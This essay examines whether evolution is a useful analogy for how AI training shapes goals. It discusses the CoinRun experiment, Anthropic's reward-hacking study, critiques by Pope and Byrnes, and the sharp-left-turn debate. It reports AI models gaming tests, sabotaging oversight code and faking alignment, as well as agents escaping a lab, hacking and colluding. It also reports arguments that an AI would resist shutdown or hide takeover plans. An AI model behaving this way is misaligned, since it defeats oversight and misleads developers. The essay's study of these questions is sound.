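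None of this shows that the agent was a mesa-optimizer. The researchers inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour, and "move right" may be only a habit. The network had no single proxy, since the part that chose moves had learned to go right while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a location. The researchers also arranged the coincidence themselves. Still, the experiment shows, without any appeal to biology, that training on the correct objective does not guarantee the corresponding goal.

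### What training does to language models

Language models are first trained to predict huge amounts of human writing, so they begin their later training having already learned far more than a video-game agent has. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating would work. One cheat was to end the test program early with a signal that every test had passed.

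The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear better behaved than it was. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

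Oddly, one of the most effective remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The rewards were the same with or without this permission. It seems that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being untrustworthy, and that the permission broke the association.

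This supports the book's claim that the link between training and wants is complicated. It fits the proxy explanation less well, because sabotage had not been earning the model any reward. The experiment also counts against the idea that developers are helpless, since a change of wording removed most of the damage. Animals could not be told what a reward meant during natural selection. However, the researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the percentages are not estimates of how an ordinary model behaves.

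In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for training that makes good behaviour carry over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct then dropped almost to zero on a test built around fictional dilemmas, which was a very different task. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases resembling the test improved test scores but not results in separate audits. These findings would refute the argument from evolution if it implied that good behaviour can never carry over to new situations.

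The results so far suggest that how broadly a model applies a lesson depends on how developers teach it, and that developers mostly learn a method's effect by trying it. It would therefore be rash to conclude that the problem is nearly solved.

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper and is now a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He said that he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average person, but he remained very worried about future models.

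### Whether anything could count against it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that this sort of worry is too easy to hold without evidence. They complain that chapter 4 spends more than 1,400 words on Mink and cites effectively no empirical research on whether present methods produce alien motives. They also say that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a system that developers have repeatedly trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could be used to suspect a friendly coworker of poisoning the homemade cookies they bring in.

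The book's online appendix does offer six kinds of evidence, including cases of models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users absurdly. Barnett and colleagues think these behaviours look human rather than alien, and so count against the theory. One commenter on their essay thought the distinction unimportant, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

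A model's bad behaviour is more informative than its good behaviour, so counting only the bad behaviour as confirmation is not cheating, though it can look that way. Nearly every theory predicts that a model trained to be polite will be polite, but if a model blackmails somebody in spite of its training, that needs explaining. The cookie comparison misses this difference, because nobody has spent months adjusting the coworker's brain to make them bring cookies.

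The charge does apply to the strong conclusion. If the decisive faults appear only when an AI is able to defeat its makers, good behaviour before that point could not refute the prediction, and the first clear test would come too late to be useful. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, likewise treats the book's central thesis as unproven. The modest conclusion can be tested, because the CoinRun agent could have gone for the coin. Some of the further premises can also be partly tested. Developers can record which faults they have trained out of a model and check whether these return in a more capable one.

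Barnett and colleagues expected developers to notice and correct problems while AI was still moderately powerful. Both sides could cite events from the following summer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recall that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July, agents were hacking other companies. Groups of them had worked together to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access.

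Those agents were not trying to kill anyone, and people found out in time to respond, as Barnett and colleagues had predicted. But OpenAI did not disclose the matter until the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was worse than the company had first implied. Correcting faults as they appear works only if developers see and report them promptly. The episode is weak evidence about the comparison with evolution, because agents may cheat for many reasons and a desire for some proxy is just one of them.

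### Wars, rockets and direct evidence

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects instead that the comparison is out of date. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, so it is reasonable to guess that the next war will too. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine from that statistic, because almost any direct evidence about that war would be better. Similarly, Peralice thinks a broad analogy with evolution may have been a fair starting point in 2005. Researchers can now train AI systems and watch what they do in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is more useful than the analogy.

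For predictions about today's models this seems right. The history of contraception is not a useful guide to whether safety training on conversations will carry over to coding. But the worry is mostly about AI that does not exist yet and that will have options no present system has. Drawing conclusions about such AI requires extrapolation from either evolution or experiments on current models, but the experiments are a much closer case and should get most of the weight.

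Peralice accepts a weak form of the argument, that if a process selects things by some criterion and those things have goals, their goals need not be to satisfy the criterion as well as possible. Peralice rejects any stronger form, even as a teaching aid. Nothing in daily life resembles movement in space, so a beginner in rocketry who keeps asking what it is *like* should learn how it works instead, and Peralice thinks people should learn about AI in the same way.

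A commenter on the post thought the real argument had never depended on evolution. When training adjusts a huge number of values until the error is low, people cannot tell from the low error how the network achieves it, so they cannot safely infer what it will do elsewhere without studying it further. The red doors example illustrates this without any biology. On this view, human evolution is one piece of evidence among several, perhaps the most vivid, and someone who stopped using it would still have to explain why the agent ran past the coin.

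## Is training an AI like natural selection?

Gradient descent directly changes the numbers that produce a neural network's behaviour. Natural selection shapes behaviour less directly. It changes which genes are common, those genes affect how a brain grows, and the brain then learns over a lifetime. Critics who reject evolution as a guide to AI often begin their argument with this extra stage of learning.

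### Genomes, brains and code

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the objection at length in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work out unfamiliar subjects for itself, as people can. Byrnes breaks the comparison with evolution into three claims. Programmers will write an automatic search, such as gradient descent, which finds some other program. The search will do the real design work, so that people look at the program it found and cannot tell how it works. And that program will be the AGI on its own, with no further help from the search. Human brains fit this pattern, since nobody answers a hard question by having children and waiting for a cleverer descendant. Byrnes expected AGI to fit at most two of the three claims, and he prefers a different comparison:

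| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that programmers write to train a system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained system behaves |

Here the engineers take evolution's place. Byrnes points out that people who wanted flying machines studied wings and air, rather than breeding generations of random body shapes and keeping the ones that flew best. He also thinks automatic search suits programs that need little computing power to run but are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer, but it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out.

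People designed the learning algorithms behind today's language models, but gradient descent produced most of what happens inside the models, and a trained model can pick up a new task from its instructions without any change to its parameters. Byrnes noted that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could do this to some extent, but he doubted that it would be enough for AGI. Later models do so much more of it that his doubt is now less plausible. Byrnes did not offer his objection as reassurance, as he had no idea which route to AGI would be easier to make safe.

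Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, adds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that every human brain starts learning afresh. He therefore regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, so it is no surprise if they behave differently. Modern people came to like ice cream by eating it and enjoying it during their own lives. In the usual account, by contrast, evolution trained humans on the savannah and they later encountered ice cream, much as researchers trained the CoinRun agent on one set of levels and tested it on another.

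This weakens the parallel with the CoinRun agent, which had finished learning before anyone moved the coin. But the mismatch remains, because a modern child still learns from the inherited pleasure of sweet things. A developer who chooses a reward that works well in one setting, and lets a system go on learning from it in another, could be similarly surprised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not reassured by Pope's point either, because if a system's goals depend on the details of its training, developers who keep changing those details should expect the goals to change. Pope replied that he could not see where else a system's goals would come from, if not from the details of its training.

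The two processes also seem to differ because mutations are random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to go. Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, proved that this matters less than it appears. His basic model treats a genome as a fixed list of numbers, *x*, with a fitness score *f*(*x*) that never changes. A mutation adds a tiny random change *ε*, equally likely in every direction. Parent and mutant compete, the fitter one is more likely to win, and they never mix genes. In a simple version, the mutant wins with probability ½ + *k*[*f*(*x* + *ε*) − *f*(*x*)], where *k* is a small positive number. For tiny mutations the difference in fitness is close to *ε* · ∇*f*(*x*), where ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. The average change in the genome is then

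E[*ε*(½ + *k* *ε* · ∇*f*(*x*))] = *kσ*²∇*f*(*x*),

where *σ*² is the variance of the mutation in each number. The ½ drops out because opposite mutations cancel. So selection on blind mutations moves the genome, on average, straight up the gradient. Sourbut found that larger populations and mixed genes give a similar result, provided that the fitness score stays fixed and the population never splits into separate species.

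One critic disputed that this is an equivalence. Suppose some training examples push two of a network's numbers up together and others push both down, so the pushes average to zero. Real training uses a few examples at a time, so the two numbers will still change randomly, but always together, whereas in Sourbut's model they change independently. The critic also thought the result almost inevitable, because if mutations favour no direction, only the slope of *f* could give the average change a direction. Sourbut granted that he had not matched the randomness of real training but thought this unimportant for the conclusions people usually draw.

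The proof answers the objection that random mutation alone makes the comparison worthless, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's or Pope's objections, because it ties the score directly to the genome and leaves out the lifetime of learning between the two. Sourbut later listed this omission himself. He thinks natural selection acts on something more like the settings and rewards of a training run than like a finished mind.

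### How much a genome can hold

When the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked how natural selection and AI training differ, Yudkowsky answered that the main difference is how much information gets through. The human genome has three billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, which makes 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky supposed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring. That leaves 7.5 megabytes of instructions for a brain with 100 trillion connections, so everything else in an adult's head has to come from growth and learning. Selection also adds to the instructions slowly, because even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to become common enough for other mutations to build on it.

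Gradient descent can adjust much more information. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 25,000 times as much as the genome's 7.5 megabytes of instructions, and a single training step can change all of the numbers. One reader reasonably asked whether the genome corresponds to those numbers or to the programmers' code. In Byrnes's table it corresponds to the code, which is also small. The network's numbers are more like the connections in an adult's brain, which has more than 100 billion of them.

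Yudkowsky thinks the lack of room helps to explain why people are kind. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares guess that early humans needed to predict one another to tell friends from future traitors. An easy way to do that was to use their own brains as models of other people's, which took only a simple addition to the brain because the brains were already alike. This modelling was never quite separate from real feeling, so people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. A network at the start of training has no toes, no pain and no humanlike brain to reuse, so it has to learn about people as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would not count on kindness even in creatures that had evolved, and would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders such as humans.

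On this account, the difference between the two processes makes AI more worrying than the human example suggests. But the account is a guess about prehistory, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, and it shows at most that AI will not become kind for the reason people did. Developers might still be able to train for kindness. The argument is also in tension with Yudkowsky's main use of evolution. He relies on a similarity between selection and gradient descent to predict that an AI's goals won't match the training target, but on a difference between them to predict that the AI won't care about people. Both predictions could be right, but each needs separate support.

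Optimists draw the opposite lesson from the same difference. A genome had no practical way to encode the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made people want it. A language model can define inclusive genetic fitness on request and describe in detail how its developers would like it to behave. Developers can therefore try to attach a motive to a concept the model already has. This is a real advantage but a limited one, because a model can understand what its developers want without being motivated to do it.

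### Who sets the target

Natural selection had no goal, which the philosopher William MacAskill considers its most basic difference from AI training. Developers care how an AI will behave outside its training, and they can prepare for it. They can watch it in many situations, including some designed to bring out its worst behaviour. They can shape one mind in detail, while selection only favours some random variants over others. Their tools give them a partial view inside the network, and they can train against a general desire to multiply or gain power, which natural selection strongly favoured.

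In 2026 another critic of the book proposed dog breeding as a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and what environment they live in, much as developers choose a model's training text and rewards. Breeding has worked rather well over some ten thousand years. Dogs have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and seeing a human face raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should work even better, since it doesn't have to wait for useful variations to appear, as breeders do.

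The critic also thought developers had an advantage over parents. Parents cannot stop a child's brain from rewarding some acts of cruelty or deceit, but developers can choose what to reward. This overstates developers' control. They choose the scoring rule, but a model can earn a high score in ways they did not foresee, as one did when Anthropic's researchers trained it on tasks where it could cheat. The critic also had doubts about dogs, because a superintelligent dog might decide to replace humans with more devoted owners.

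Defenders of the older comparison reply that dogs have never faced the decisive change, which is going from a few ways of satisfying their wants to a great many. Humans went through that change, and an AI that could overpower its makers would go through a similar one. No test reproduces that situation. Developers could give an AI power gradually, but an AI that planned to take over might behave well until it had enough power to succeed. They could also try to trick it into believing that it can take over, but a capable AI might see through the trick. Tests can still catch systems that misbehave earlier or fall for the trick, and tools for looking inside a network might reveal a plan that the system's behaviour does not.

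A separate claim is that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that are good at spreading and holding on to power, whatever any one developer intends. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that as long as people choose which systems to copy, the process is closer to domestication and may favour docile ones. They agree that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision could be very dangerous. This debate is about which systems survive, in the market or outside human control, and it would matter even if gradient descent were nothing like evolution.

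### The sharp left turn

Soares also uses the comparison in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) to support his prediction of a "sharp left turn", a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. Humans are his main example. They could reach the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because the abilities that helped their ancestors survive also worked for rocketry. The link between human behaviour and fitness did not carry over in the same way.

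Soares attributes the asymmetry to what training teaches. Many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, since a false belief leads to failed predictions in physics and in cooking alike, so capable systems come to reason in similar ways. But a system can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes it towards the goal its developers intended. A system that reasons well will also infer that being switched off would prevent it from reaching most goals, and Soares expects this to override whatever habits of obedience it learned earlier. He does not assume that the AI rewrites its own code, because humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

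Pope thinks the human jump has a specific explanation that does not apply to AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only genes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on part of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates.

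In the same period, natural selection updates the species once. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture still gets about 126,000 updates. Culture then changes roughly 100,000 times faster than genes, assuming that a brain update carries at least as much information as a generation of selection. Pope's inputs are rough guesses, but even if only one part in ten million survived, culture would still be more than 100 times faster, so the conclusion that culture changes faster is fairly safe.

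AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each one also uses far more computing than the last. If every model used four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest. Saving everything they had learned would help, but not 100,000-fold. Pope writes that for AI to repeat the human jump for the same reason, a developer would have to build a learner whose goals did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that produced it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company, run by insane space clowns, that uses landmines as hubcaps; other companies can learn almost nothing from its cars exploding.

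Pope concludes that if we understand why humans took off, and that cause is absent from AI, there is no reason to mention evolution at all in forecasts of AI progress. Mowshowitz calls this "quite a leap" in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that this standard would require people to discard nearly every forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Even from the clowns, he would learn that a leading manufacturer can build an obviously dangerous product.

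The disagreement is partly about probability. Pope argues that an event supports a theory only if the theory made the event more likely. His account of culture predicts the human jump with near certainty whether or not minds in general tend to take sharp left turns, so the jump is not evidence either way about that tendency. Mowshowitz argues that if civilization had taken millions of years to develop and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, we would surely worry less about AI, so the actual history should make us worry somewhat more. Pope considers that alternative history close to impossible. His reasoning is valid, but it requires great confidence in an explanation that he supports with rough estimates. The human jump is probably still weak evidence for Soares's prediction.

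Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly by other means, for instance if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects these advances to be less abrupt than humanity's and thinks developers could study them beforehand by experimenting on existing systems. Mowshowitz thinks both mechanisms look much like culture.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of the jump in human abilities. As well as passing ideas on, people judge which ones make sense, discard the bad ones and build on the rest. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics than anyone had taught them. Byrnes expects a sharp change when AI can do this in every field. He wrote that the models released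 by then could not yet do it to any significant degree. That judgement is out of date for mathematics, where AI has since solved famous open problems. However, software can check a proof more reliably than anything can check a business plan or a legal strategy.

Byrnes keeps what he thinks is right in the comparison by replacing evolution with Ev, a demigod designer who lives 100,000 years ago and wants humans to spread their genes. She gives them a good learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and a dislike of pain. She tests them in Africa, fixes some faults and goes away. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Unlike natural selection, Ev had foresight and ran tests, but humans still surprised her because they had invented options that did not exist when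 she tested them. The story is fiction, so it isn't further evidence, but it does show that the worry still applies even though engineers are not like evolution.

Unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, developers can keep watching their AI. Optimists such as Pope add that it is easier to know what people want than to know how to achieve it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes accepts this for an AI whose motives are robust, but he is unsure whether the motives will stay the same while the AI keeps learning and finding new options, and he is mostly pessimistic. Supervision would help, but an AI that runs a company has to keep working out things its supervisors do not know, and the more of this it does alone, the closer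 its developers come to Ev's position.
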